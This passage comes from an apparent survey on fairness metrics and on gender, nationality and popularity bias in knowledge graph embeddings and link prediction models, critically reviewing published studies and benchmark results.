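Let Y = 1 mean that a person is an engineer, Ŷ = 1 mean that the model predicts they are, and G be the person's gender. The measures differ in which probability must be equal for men and women.

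| Measure | What must be equal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ G) | The share of people whom the model labels engineers |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G) | The share of real engineers whom the model finds (the true positive rate, or recall) |
| Equalized odds | The same, plus P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) | Recall, and the share of non-engineers whom the model wrongly labels engineers (the false positive rate) |
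| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, G) | The share of the model's "engineers" who really are engineers (precision) |

Papers usually report the gap between the groups. *Fairness in Graph Learning Augmented with Machine Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines ΔSP as the absolute difference in the first row and ΔEO as the absolute difference in the second. Zero means no gap, and the absolute value doesn't show which group does worse.

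Schwertmann and colleagues define demographic parity as in the table, but the male and female "selection rates" they report add up to 1 for every model, for example 0.76 and 0.24 for TransE. These figures must therefore be the proportions of men and women among the people given each label, not the share of each gender who get it. Because 85% of the people in the test data are men, even a model that ignored gender would show a large gap on this measure.

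Deciding whether a gap counts as bias requires a threshold. Das and Soni call an occupation male-biased if the model finds its male members sufficiently more often than its female members, or if those rates are equal and the false positive rate is sufficiently higher for men. For gender, they set each threshold at the average gap across occupations minus one standard deviation. Whether an occupation counts as biased therefore depends partly on which other occupations are in the study. They included occupations with as few as two men and two women, so some of the rates may be based on one or two people.

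### An example with unequal base rates

The *base rate* is the share of a group who really have the occupation. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are engineers. The table compares four classifiers, and each cell gives the figure for men, then for women.

| Classifier | Labelled engineer | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50%, 20% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
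| Equal shares | 35%, 35% | 70%, 100% | 0%, 19% | 100%, 57% |
| Equal error rates | 45%, 24% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 89%, 67% |
| Equal recall and precision | 45%, 18% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 2.5% | 89%, 89% |

The perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points. To satisfy demographic parity, the second classifier misses 15 male engineers and wrongly labels 15 women as engineers. Hardt and colleagues regard this conflict with accuracy as a serious flaw of demographic parity. They add that a classifier can satisfy the measure by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it chooses the same percentage of each group.

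That objection assumes the recorded facts are a fair standard. If women's jobs are missing from the graph, or if past discrimination kept women out of engineering, a classifier can match the records perfectly and still reproduce the bias. Measuring demographic parity would at least reveal the difference between predictions for women and men.

The choice of measure also depends on how the predictions are used. Equal opportunity suits a recruiter's search for engineers, where the main harm is overlooking someone qualified. Predictive parity matters more when software adds predicted facts to a graph automatically, because precision determines what share of the added statements about each group is false.

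### Why the measures conflict

The third classifier has equal error rates but unequal precision, and no adjustment could fix this while leaving its error rates as they are. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for its precision. Out of everyone in the group, p × TPR are correct positives and (1 − p) × FPR are false ones. The ratio of false to correct positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

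FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to show that a classifier with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ. The paper studies COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, using a table of people, not a graph. ProPublica had correctly reported a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and the tool's developer had correctly replied that its precision was equal. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

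The usual statement of the result allows two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. For yes-or-no labels the equation allows slightly more. A classifier that finds only half the engineers in each group but never labels anyone else an engineer has equal recall, a false positive rate of zero and perfect precision for both. The conflict therefore requires unequal base rates and at least some false positives. (There is also a useless exception, a classifier whose positive predictions are all wrong.)

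*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for probabilities. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first is that, in each group, about 70% of the people given a probability of 70% are engineers, and likewise for every other probability. The second is that the average probability is the same for male and female engineers, and the third is that it is the same for male and female non-engineers. Raw link prediction scores such as Finn's 1.25 are not probabilities, so they would have to be converted before the theorem applied.

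The fourth classifier above satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity, although Schwertmann and colleagues write that the two cannot both hold except in trivial cases. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains that both can hold with unequal base rates if the false positive rates differ. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) states that demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are useless.

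In practice, small gaps may be acceptable. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) showed that many models can come close to equal precision and equal error rates at once if the base rates differ only moderately. With base rates of 50% and 45%, the third classifier's precision would be 89% and 87%, respectively. For rare occupations, precision can differ much more even when the base rates are closer. If 2% of men and 0.5% of women have a particular job, the same error rates give a precision of 14% for men and 4% for women.

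### Flagging biased relations automatically

All these measures require someone to choose the sensitive attribute first. Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, argue that this choice can be biased and that less obvious relations, such as a person's given name, may go unnoticed. Their program ranks the relations that describe people by how much predictions of profession differ with each one.

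For nationality, it would compare people who have a given nationality with everyone else, repeat this for each nationality, and average the results. It uses the embedding score of Fisher and colleagues and two measures based on a separate classifier, which predicts profession from the embeddings. The first, demographic parity distance, is the gap between the groups in how often the classifier predicts each profession, added up over all professions. The second, predictive parity distance, is described as a comparison of precision, but its formula compares recall, so it tests equal opportunity.

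On FB15K-237, a Freebase extract, nationality had a higher demographic parity distance than gender or languages with all four embedding models, at 0.28 to 0.36. Gender had the lowest, at 0.13 to 0.19. On Wikidata5M, a large Wikidata extract, the relation with the highest distance was the position a person plays on a sports team, at more than 1.1. This difference is hardly unfair, since a goalkeeper is probably a footballer. Given name scored between 0.51 and 0.63, and Keidar and colleagues suggested debiasing it. The program therefore lists candidates, and a person must still decide which differences are unfair.

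Das and colleagues object that demographic parity distance depends more on bias in the recorded facts than on the embedding, and that it also depends on the classifier and the number of classes. The objection is sound, since a classifier that guesses at random scores close to zero on any graph. The choice of classes also changes the result. Suppose the share of people the classifier labels as engineers is 10 percentage points higher among men, and the share it labels as nurses is 10 points higher among women. The distance is 0.2, but it falls to zero if both jobs are put into the class "other". Keidar and colleagues used the five most common professions for FB15K-237 and the ten most common for Wikidata5M, so the figures for the two graphs are not comparable.

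Small groups can also score high by chance, because absolute differences cannot cancel out. If a classifier assigned ten people at random to ten equally common professions, their distance from a large comparison group would average about 0.7. Keidar and colleagues dropped values that appeared fewer than ten times in the test data, but many given names could still have been only slightly above that limit, so chance might explain part of the high score for given name. They suggested statistical significance tests as future work. A simple test would be to shuffle the names among people and see how much the score falls.

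### Treating similar people alike

Group measures compare averages and cannot show why a model made a prediction. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can get identical results on any measure that uses only predictions, true labels and group membership, even if they have different causes and people might intuitively judge their fairness differently.

*Individual fairness* requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Luo and colleagues describe a consistency score for graphs:

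consistency = 1 − (sum of |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| × Mᵢⱼ) / (sum of Mᵢⱼ)

The sums run over all pairs of people, ŷ is the prediction, and Mᵢⱼ is how similar persons i and j are. Choosing M is difficult. For example, Eva and Finn each have a recorded gender and a recorded parent. If gender is left out of M, they count as similar, and their different job predictions lower the score.

The similarity matrix M can also come from the links, and then homophily can hide discrimination. For example, if two women are similar only to each other, and two men likewise, a model that labels both men as engineers but neither woman gets a perfect consistency score of 1, because it treats the people in each similar pair the same.

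### What if this person had been a man?

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same had that person's sensitive attribute been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that changing only the entry for gender is not enough, because gender influences a person's other features. The full procedure needs a causal model, which specifies what influences what. One changes the attribute in the model, works out what else would have changed, and runs the classifier again.

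*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two ways to summarise the results. The positive switch rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive, and the negative switch rate is the share of positive predictions that become negative. In this paper, "graph" means a diagram of causes, not a knowledge graph.

On a knowledge graph, the simplest test is to replace (Eva, gender, female) with (Eva, gender, male) and retrain the model. In the small TransE example, Eva and Finn differ only in their gender triples, so this would change her predicted job from nurse to engineer. But if Eva had been a boy, she might also have gone to a different school, married someone else or had different colleagues, and the test does not change these facts.

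Keeping the neighbours fixed can also change what the remaining links mean. If we relabel Ben as a woman, his marriage to Ada becomes a same-sex marriage, and the prediction may change because of that rather than because of Ben's gender. If we relabel a player on a women's national team, she becomes a man on a women's team, a combination that may not appear in the training data. If we relabel Eva, a graph neural network would still use the facts that her mother is a woman and a nurse to compute Eva's vector, so we might measure little change even if gender had a strong effect through her family. But if we let the neighbours change, we have to decide how far to go, since they have relatives and colleagues too.

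Researchers working on graph neural networks have tried several compromises. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) criticises simply flipping a person's sensitive attribute, because this assumes that the attribute affects neither the person's other features nor their links. A method called GEAR changes the attribute for both the person and their neighbours, then generates a new version of the graph, but according to the paper, the results are still unrealistic. Another method, CAF, searches for a real person with the same label, similar features and a different sensitive attribute. This avoids inventing impossible people, but the two people may differ in ways the graph does not record, so the comparison does not show what would have happened to either of them with a different sensitive attribute.

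No one has a reliable causal model of how gender affects all the facts in Wikidata, so a counterfactual result on such a graph is hard to interpret unless the researchers state exactly which triples they changed.

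## How much of a graph's bias reaches predicted facts about people?

Embeddings trained on Wikidata and Freebase pick up associations between occupations and gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality. It is much less clear that training worsens a graph's skew. When researchers compared predictions with recorded facts, the share of men among people predicted to have an occupation was often about the same as in the graph, or slightly lower. Some of the most striking results are based on very few people or on measures that depend on the size of the data.

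### Which associations do embeddings learn?

In 2019, Fisher and colleagues published the first study of social bias in knowledge graph embeddings. They trained TransE on Wikidata, and TransE and ComplEx on a Freebase extract called FB3M. They then moved people's vectors slightly towards male or female and recorded which occupation scores rose most, leaving out occupations with fewer than 20 people. The table shows some of the TransE results for Wikidata.

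| Occupation | Men | Women | Women's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 6,664 | 280 | 4% | 0.121 towards male |
| Engineer | 27,333 | 1,124 | 4% | 0.103 towards male |
| Priest | 21,781 | 270 | 1% | 0.089 towards male |
| Nun | 8 | 1,754 | over 99% | 0.174 towards female |
| Activist | 1,344 | 2,102 | 61% | 0.110 towards female |
| Nurse | 212 | 1,896 | 90% | 0.108 towards female |

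Nuns are women by definition, so associating nun with female is harmless, but many people would want the scores for banker, engineer and nurse to be neutral. The scores follow the graph's gender mix only loosely. Banker scores as more male than priest, although a larger share of priests are men. ComplEx gave similar results on FB3M, with trumpeter and football manager among the most male occupations and nurse and fashion model among the most female.

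The study also compared pairs of ethnic groups, religions and nationalities. The embedding associated publishers more with Jewish people than with African Americans, even though Wikidata listed 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. Fisher and colleagues found this hard to explain, but it matches the difference in the proportion of publishers in each group. Wikidata labelled only 1,588 people as Jewish and 16,280 as African American, so about 1% of the first group were publishers and 0.1% of the second.

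Some associations are plainly harmful. "Terrorist" was among the 20 occupations that TransE linked most strongly to Islam relative to Catholicism. Wikidata listed 37 Muslims and one Catholic with that occupation.

All these results are changes in scores, not in the occupations that the models predict.

### Do different models learn the same associations?

If a bias came straight from the graph, different models should show bias in roughly the same occupations. Das and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Wikidata entries on people from 12 countries and the Arabian Peninsula. They trained TransE and ComplEx on a single graph of 22 million triples covering all 13 places. For each place, they ranked occupations from most to least biased using Fisher and colleagues' measure.

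The two models' lists barely overlapped. In France, Germany, the UK and the US, none of TransE's 20 most male-biased occupations was among ComplEx's top 20. TransE's highest-ranked occupations tended to be general terms such as "sportsman" and "leader", while ComplEx's tended to be more unusual ones such as "adventurer" and "charlatan".

Das and colleagues measured the overlap by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They noted relatively high overlap for Kenya and the Arabian Peninsula, but these places have few occupations, so any two long lists must share many of them. Two lists of 80 drawn at random from Kenya's 100 occupations would share about 64, a similarity of 64/96 ≈ 0.67. The last column below gives this chance level for each place.

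| Place | Occupations | Male-biased top 80 | Female-biased top 80 | Two random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Arabian Peninsula | 200 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| India | 430 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Germany | 1,183 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| United States | 1,886 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Across the 13 places, the TransE and ComplEx lists of male-biased occupations agreed more than expected by chance only in Kenya and the Arabian Peninsula. Their lists of female-biased occupations agreed somewhat more than expected by chance everywhere except Kenya. At least one of the two models must have produced a poor ranking, so a ranking of the "most biased occupations" from a single model is weak evidence about the graph. DistMult also disagreed with both, but it was much worse at link prediction, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23, against 0.68 for TransE and 0.77 for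 ComplEx.

Das and colleagues also report that the lists vary between places, more so with ComplEx. The average overlap between two places' top 20 male-biased occupations was about 0.16 with ComplEx and 0.24 with TransE. They attribute the variation to culture, and give sitarist in India and Islamic jurist in the Arabian Peninsula as examples.

For ComplEx, the lists can differ between places only because each place has its own set of eligible occupations, those with at least one man and one woman on record there. An occupation's bias score is the same everywhere, because it does not depend on which people one averages over and all 13 places share one set of embeddings. Sitarist, for example, has the same score in India as in Kenya. The ComplEx comparison therefore shows which occupations Wikidata records in each country, not how gender bias varies between countries.

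### Does training change the bias in the data?

Das and colleagues also ranked occupations by their bias in the data, measured as the difference between men's and women's shares, and compared these rankings with the embedding lists. For each of the 20 most biased occupations in the data, they subtracted the reciprocal of its rank in the embedding list from the reciprocal of its rank in the data, then averaged the differences. The average would be highest, at about 0.18, if all 20 were far down the embedding list. The averages for TransE and ComplEx ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. They conclude that training had altered the bias in the data.

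Part of the difference probably comes from the measures. The data measure tends to rank common occupations, such as footballer and actor, higher, but the embedding measure does not. On FB13, a small Freebase extract, Bourli found that the embedding measure's correlation with an occupation's popularity was weak, between −0.28 and 0.19. The two lists could therefore differ even if training had preserved every association in the graph.

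Bourli's own comparison used the projection measure, which does tend to rise with popularity. On a Wikidata extract with 16 million triples, the correlation between data bias and embedding bias was close to zero with TransE (−0.14 for male-biased occupations and −0.07 for female-biased ones). With TransH, a variant that adjusts the entity vectors for each relation, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. Even with TransE, 75% of the male-biased occupations and 98% of the female-biased ones had the same direction of bias in the embeddings as in the data. So the direction of a bias usually carries over into the embeddings, but how well its relative strength carries over depends on the model.

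### Predicting hidden occupations in 21 places

Das and Soni tested actual predictions in 2025, using Wikidata entries on people from 20 countries and the Arabian Peninsula. Their method, AuditLP, is the yes-or-no test described earlier, which uses a classifier to recover occupation triples they deleted before training the embeddings. They kept the ratio of men to women when choosing which triples to delete, left each person's gender in the graph, and tested the classifier on 20% of the examples.

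Deleting the triples stops the embedding model from storing the answer in the person's vector. But the person's other occupations may remain, so the classifier could predict that someone is a novelist partly because the graph lists them as a poet.

When Das and Soni call the occupation "engineer" male-biased, they mostly mean that the classifier correctly identifies a larger share of the male engineers than of the female engineers. The classifier does not necessarily label too many men as engineers.

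The study compared TransE and DistMult with two newer models, CompGCN, a graph neural network, and GeKC, which turns embedding models into generative ones. Averaged over occupations and places, the true positive rates for men and women were 90% and 86% with TransE, 84% and 83% with DistMult, 85% and 85% with CompGCN, and 90% and 81% with GeKC. GeKC was the most accurate overall and had the largest gap between men and women. The average gaps between people aged 19 to 45 and those aged 60 to 90 were at most four percentage points.

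Individual occupations varied more. In France, Germany and Spain, engineer, doctor and professor were male-biased, while volleyball player and blogger were female-biased. Almost everywhere, boxer and police officer were biased towards younger people, and computer scientist was biased towards older people.

Many of these labels must rest on tiny samples. Even an occupation with ten women in a country has only about one woman in the test set, so a single prediction can decide its label. The gender and age labels are also not comparable. The cut-off for a gender label was one standard deviation below the average gap, while the cut-off for an age label was one standard deviation above it. If the gaps were normally distributed, the first rule would label about 84% of occupations as biased and the second about 16%.

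### Does bias divide the Global North from the Global South?

The AuditLP study's main claim is that bias patterns separate the Global North (broadly, richer countries) from the Global South. Das and Soni counted each place's male-biased, female-biased and neutral occupations, split the two biased categories by which error rate differed, and grouped places with similar counts. All four models produced a rough North–South split. With TransE, the average income per person was about $44,800 and $30,600 in the two northern groups and $11,800 in the southern one.

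These groups could instead reflect how much data Wikidata has on each country. The study does not mention dividing the counts by the number of occupations. Suppose one country has 400 male-biased, 400 female-biased and 200 neutral occupations, and another has 40, 40 and 20. Their proportions are identical, but a method that compares the raw counts would place them far apart.

The occupation counts in the 2023 study by Das and colleagues support this explanation. Of the 12 places that appear in both studies, CompGCN puts all those with at least 527 occupations in the northern group, including Brazil, and all those with 430 or fewer in the southern group. South Korea, New Zealand and Israel, which are not among the 12, are also in the southern group. CompGCN divides the 21 places into the same two groups for age as for gender, which would be a strange coincidence if the groups reflected national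 attitudes to women.

Data coverage does not fully explain the north-south split, since GeKC put Argentina, with 420 occupations, in the northern group and Russia, with 676, in the southern one. The grouping method may also have compared proportions, which would make the size of the counts matter less. Coverage could still have an effect, because error rates based on one or two people are often exactly equal or very far apart. One could test this by sampling the same number of people and occupations from every country and checking whether the split remains.

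Das and Soni's lists do not support their suggestion that "intellectually driven" occupations tend to be male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, and that physical ones tend to show the reverse. With TransE, businessperson, physician and photographer are listed under both patterns. Swimmer is female-biased in the North with TransE but male-biased there with CompGCN and GeKC.

### Are more accurate models less fair?

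GeKC had the highest accuracy and the largest gender gap, and Schwertmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. They trained TransE, DistMult and RotatE on 3.1 million Wikidata triples about people and compared them with two versions of SimKGC, which uses the language model BERT to process the opening section of each entity's English Wikipedia article. Those openings usually state a person's occupation, so SimKGC had a large advantage. Over all relations, it ranked the correct tail first 60% of the time, compared with 22% to 32% for the graph-only models.

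The table gives the average share of people in each occupation whom the models found.

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 9% | 5% |
| DistMult | 11% | 11% |
| RotatE | 8% | 5% |
| SimKGC, basic version | 32% | 41% |
| SimKGC, with extra false triples in training | 31% | 43% |

Schwertmann and colleagues concluded that the models with text were more biased. SimKGC has the largest gap, 12 percentage points, but it favours women. The graph-only models have small gaps partly because they are so often wrong. A model that finds 9% of men and no women, for example, has a gap of only 9 points. In relative terms, TransE is more unequal than SimKGC. It found women about 56% as often as men, while the second version of SimKGC found men 72% as often as women.

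The test set is also too small to support a conclusion about women. Of the 1,020 test triples for people with a known gender, 149 concern women, and only six of those women are lawyers. One prediction therefore changes the result for female lawyers by 17 percentage points. If the model found three of the six, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 12% to 88%.

The averages make the problem worse because they give all nine occupation classes equal weight. A model's answer for the only female footballer changes women's average by 11 points, nearly as much as SimKGC's whole gap.

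Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. The paper defines its score as the average of each occupation's absolute gap, but the published figures match the difference between men's and women's averages. If a model found 20 percentage points more of the male lawyers than of the female lawyers, and the reverse for poets, those two gaps would add up to zero.

SimKGC also had the highest demographic parity gap, at 0.57, against 0.32 to 0.51 for the graph-only models. It looks worse on this measure largely because its predictions are closer to the recorded facts. By the study's calculation, a model that made no mistakes would have a gap of about 0.67, higher than any model tested.

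The results show that a model can have small gaps between groups and still work badly for everyone. Testing whether text adds bias would require data on hundreds of women in each occupation, and a comparison of SimKGC's predictions with and without gendered words such as "she" and "actress" in the articles.

### Do models amplify the skew?

In the family example, a model's predictions doubled the gender gap among engineers. To test whether this happens with real graphs, one can use a model to predict which people are most likely to have a given occupation, then compare the gender mix of the predicted group with that of the people recorded as having it.

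Bourli did this for the five most male-biased and five most female-biased occupations in the Wikidata extract. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the dominant gender's share of the model's answers exceeded the expected share.

| Model and occupations | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, male-biased | +2.0 | +4.0 | +4.4 | +3.6 |
| TransE, female-biased | +16.0 | +7.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
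| TransH, male-biased | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| TransH, female-biased | +8.0 | +6.0 | +4.8 | +0.6 |

Bourli concluded that embeddings amplify bias in many cases. The largest excess, 16 points, is eight of the 50 people in the top 10s for five occupations. In the top 100, the excess is at most 3.6 points. The results for FB13 were more erratic. With TransH, British people's share of the top five for British-biased occupations was 44 points higher than expected, or 11 people out of 25, while Catholics' share for Catholic-biased occupations was 8 points lower than expected. The test could not detect amplification for African American-biased occupations because the expected share was already 100%.

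Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, argue that the bias comes from the data rather than the models. They trained TransE and DistMult on small extracts from Wikidata and DBpedia, then used each model to find the 100 people most likely to have each of five common occupations. Neither extract included reliable gender data, so they looked up people's gender in the full Wikidata. They then added women until the five occupations were closer to gender balance, and repeated the test. These are the TransE results for the Wikidata extract.

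| Occupation | Women in original graph | Women in top 100 | Women in balanced graph | Women in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4% | 20.0% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| Writer | 24.8% | 25.3% | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Actor | 57.1% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Football player | 0.9% | 2.0% | 49.5% | 91.9% |
| Physicist | 1.8% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 44.0% |

On the original graphs, the predicted share of women was always within 11 percentage points of the actual share. Across both models and both graphs, it was higher than the actual share in 15 of the 20 comparisons and lower in three. This is evidence against amplification, but it is not very strong, because Radstok and colleagues do not mention excluding people whose occupation was in the training data, so the predictions may partly repeat that data. The skew was also still large, with men making up 98 of the 100 predicted physicists.

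The results from the balanced graphs are harder to explain if models simply reflect their data. Women made up 50% of DistMult's top 100 footballers, almost the same share as in the graph, but 92% of TransE's. Radstok and colleagues attribute such differences to greater random variation in a larger graph. But random variation should produce errors in both directions, and both models overestimated the share of women in all five occupations on the balanced Wikidata graph.

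A more likely cause is how they chose the women. They picked those who had the most relations already used in the graph and whose facts pointed to entities already in it. This made the added women unusually easy to connect to the rest of the graph, and perhaps unusually similar to one another. Adding a random sample of women would test this explanation.

The data of Schwertmann and colleagues also suggest that the predictions are less skewed than the test set. In the test set, women make up an average of 17% of the people in each occupation. Among the people the models assigned to each occupation, women's average share was between 21% and 34%.

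In these tests, models reproduced most of a graph's gender skew. They sometimes strengthened it, especially at the top of a short list, and sometimes weakened it. Most of the changes on unaltered graphs were small, and none of these studies found a consistent tendency to amplify bias across models and occupations.

### Does this harm anyone?

None of these studies tests a deployed system, but errors in public graphs do reach products. Radstok and colleagues recount that in July 2018, Google's and Apple's assistants wrongly told users that Stan Lee, of Marvel Comics, had died. The probable source was a Wikidata user's script that copied facts from Wikipedia, although neither company confirmed this. Later that year, an error from the same script led Google to include Omar Khadr, a former Guantanamo Bay detainee, in its results for "Canadian soldiers". The error came back twice before Google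 corrected its own graph by hand.

A program had copied those false facts into a graph. They were not predictions by an embedding model, and they don't show whether some groups suffer more errors than others. Whether biased predictions cause similar harm depends on what companies do with them. A company might add a predicted fact only if the model's score is very high, or only after an employee has checked it, and either rule could widen or narrow the gaps found in these experiments. Measuring the harm would require recording which predicted facts a company accepted and comparing how often facts were wrong or missing for women and men.

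## Do models fail more often on entities with few recorded facts?

Models fail more often on entities with few recorded facts, especially when such an entity is the answer the model has to find. On general and biomedical knowledge graphs, link prediction models rank common answers much higher than rare ones. Standard test sets understate the problem because most of their questions have common answers. This weakness would become a social problem if a graph covered some groups in less detail than others.

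### Why popular answers win

Each training triple adjusts the vectors of its two entities, so an entity with two triples gets far fewer useful adjustments than one with two thousand. Entities that often appear as tails also gain an advantage that has little to do with the query.

Suppose a graph lists 100 citizens of France and one citizen of Malta. All the people's vectors and the vector for *citizenship* have length one and are at right angles to each other, so no two people have anything in common. In the inner-product version of TransE, each true triple first adds half of (person + citizenship) to the country's vector. If we ignore the corrupted triples and rescale both countries' vectors to length one, we get:

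France = (100 × citizenship + the sum of 100 people) / √10,100

Malta = (citizenship + one person) / √2

For a new person who resembles nobody in the graph, France scores 100/√10,100 ≈ 0.995 and Malta scores 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. France scores higher because its vector points almost entirely in the direction of *citizenship*, while Malta's depends heavily on one particular citizen. Malta would outscore France only if the inner product of the new person's vector and that citizen's were above 0.41. If the graph had ten Maltese citizens, an inner product of just over 0.04 with each of them would be enough.

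France is a sensible guess when nothing else is known about a person, but a model that guesses this way will be right about nearly every French person and wrong about nearly every Maltese one.

### How an average hides the problem

Suppose a test has ten questions about citizenship. The answer is France for eight of them, Malta for one and Fiji for one. Malta and Fiji each appear in only one training triple.

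- **Model A** ranks France first all eight times, but ranks Malta and Fiji tenth. Its mean reciprocal rank is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.82.
- **Model B** ranks France first four times and second four times, and ranks Malta and Fiji second. Its mean reciprocal rank is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.70.

Model A looks better, although it scores only 0.1 on the rare answers and Model B scores 0.5.

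### How large is the gap?

In *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023) found that the degree of the tail, the entity the model has to predict, affected accuracy more than the degree of the head. The *tail-relation degree*, the number of training triples in which the tail occurs with the relation in question, mattered most. Once they held that number fixed, the tail's other incoming links made little difference. An entity with many incoming links can therefore still be hard to predict if it rarely occurs with that relation.

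The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of TuckER, a 2019 embedding model, on three knowledge graphs. FB15K-237 and CoDEx-M are extracts from Freebase and Wikidata, respectively, and NELL-995 is a graph that a program built from web pages.

| Tail-relation degree | FB15K-237 | CoDEx-M | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1–9 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 10–49 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
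| 50 or more | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Poorly trained vectors don't account for all of this gap. A model that used no information about the head and always ranked the most common tails first would also do well in the bottom row and badly in the top one.

For predictions about people, the relevant count depends on the direction of the question. If we ask for Eva's occupation, the answer is an occupation, so we count the people who already have that occupation in the graph. If a recruiter asks who is an engineer, the answer is a person, so we count the occupations the graph already lists for that person. Eva has none, which puts her in the top row.

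### Do synthetic triples help?

Shomer and colleagues' remedy, KG-Mixup, adds artificial training examples for tails that rarely occur with a relation:

1. Train the model once in the ordinary way to get reasonable starting vectors.
2. Take a triple with a low tail-relation degree, such as (Europe, has country, Germany).
3. Pick another triple with the same tail, such as (Belgium, borders, Germany).
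4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1. Mix the two heads' vectors as λ × Europe + (1 − λ) × Belgium, and mix the relations in the same way. Keep Germany as the tail.
5. Train on the mixture as if it were a true triple.

The mixtures exist only as vectors, so they add no false facts to the graph. Five mixtures per triple worked well, and using more made the results worse.

For tails with a degree of 1 to 9, KG-Mixup raised mean reciprocal rank by an average of 5.3% with TuckER and 9.8% with ConvE, another embedding model. Accuracy on the most common tails hardly changed. Simpler remedies, such as repeating rare triples or giving them more weight in training, usually lowered overall accuracy and often didn't help the rare tails.

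The improvement is consistent but small compared with the gap between rare and common tails. On FB15K-237, TuckER's score for the rare tails rose from 0.147 to 0.156, while its score for the most common ones was 0.71. The method also needs a true triple to start from, so it creates nothing for a tail that never occurs with the relation and would make no occupation triples for Eva.

Mixing also made the vectors of heads that share a tail more alike. That helps if the heads are similar, but on a graph of people it might strengthen group patterns. The experiments didn't test this, because they compared rare and common tails rather than groups of people.

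### Why standard benchmarks flatter models

Test questions usually come from the same skewed graph as the training data. Rossi and Matinata's 2020 paper *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* reported that less than 15% of the entities in the usual datasets account for more than 80% of the facts. On FB15K, 24% of the entities accounted for 80% of TransE's correct top-ten predictions. TransE and DistMult had similar overall Hits@10 scores, at 76% and 74%, but DistMult did better on low-degree entities and TransE did better on the few with very high degrees.

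*Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?* (Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo, 2021) gives an example from FB15K-237. Of 151 test facts about the currency of a film's budget, 146 have the answer US dollar. The models got all 146 right and the other five wrong, so they reached 97% accuracy without showing that they can tell currencies apart.

They defined three kinds of test question that a model can answer from a skew in the data:

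- **A dominant answer.** More than 75% of the training triples with this relation have the same tail. A question about a person's gender would qualify if more than 75% of the recorded genders were male.
- **A default answer.** The relation allows several tails per head, and more than half of the heads have this one. English would qualify if most people in the graph spoke it along with other languages.
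- **A near-duplicate relation.** Another relation already links the same head and tail, and usually occurs together with the one in the question.

They then removed these questions from the tests without retraining the models. The table shows how often TransE ranked the right answer first.

| Dataset | Questions removed | Hits@1 before | Hits@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | 21.3% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
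| FB15K-237 | 9.8% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| YAGO3-10 | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Judging by the FB15K-237 figures, TransE was right on about 80% of the removed questions and 15% of the rest. Removing easy questions lowers almost any model's score, so the drop does not show how the model reached its answers, although Rossi and colleagues argue that a model immune to bias would not have lost much accuracy. In YAGO3-10, most of the drop comes from two nearly interchangeable relations, "plays for" and "affiliated to", rather than from popularity. Removing only the questions with a dominant answer lowered TransE's score from 0.406 to 0.390.

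In *Tracing the Impact of Bias in Link Prediction*, Russo, Sawischa and Vidal (2024) found overrepresented entities and relations, as well as redundant information, in all seven datasets they examined. These raised TransE's reported performance. One of the datasets was WN18RR, an extract from the dictionary graph WordNet, in which Rossi and colleagues had found none of the three biases they looked for. Whether a benchmark counts as biased therefore depends partly on the definition of bias.

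### Well-studied genes

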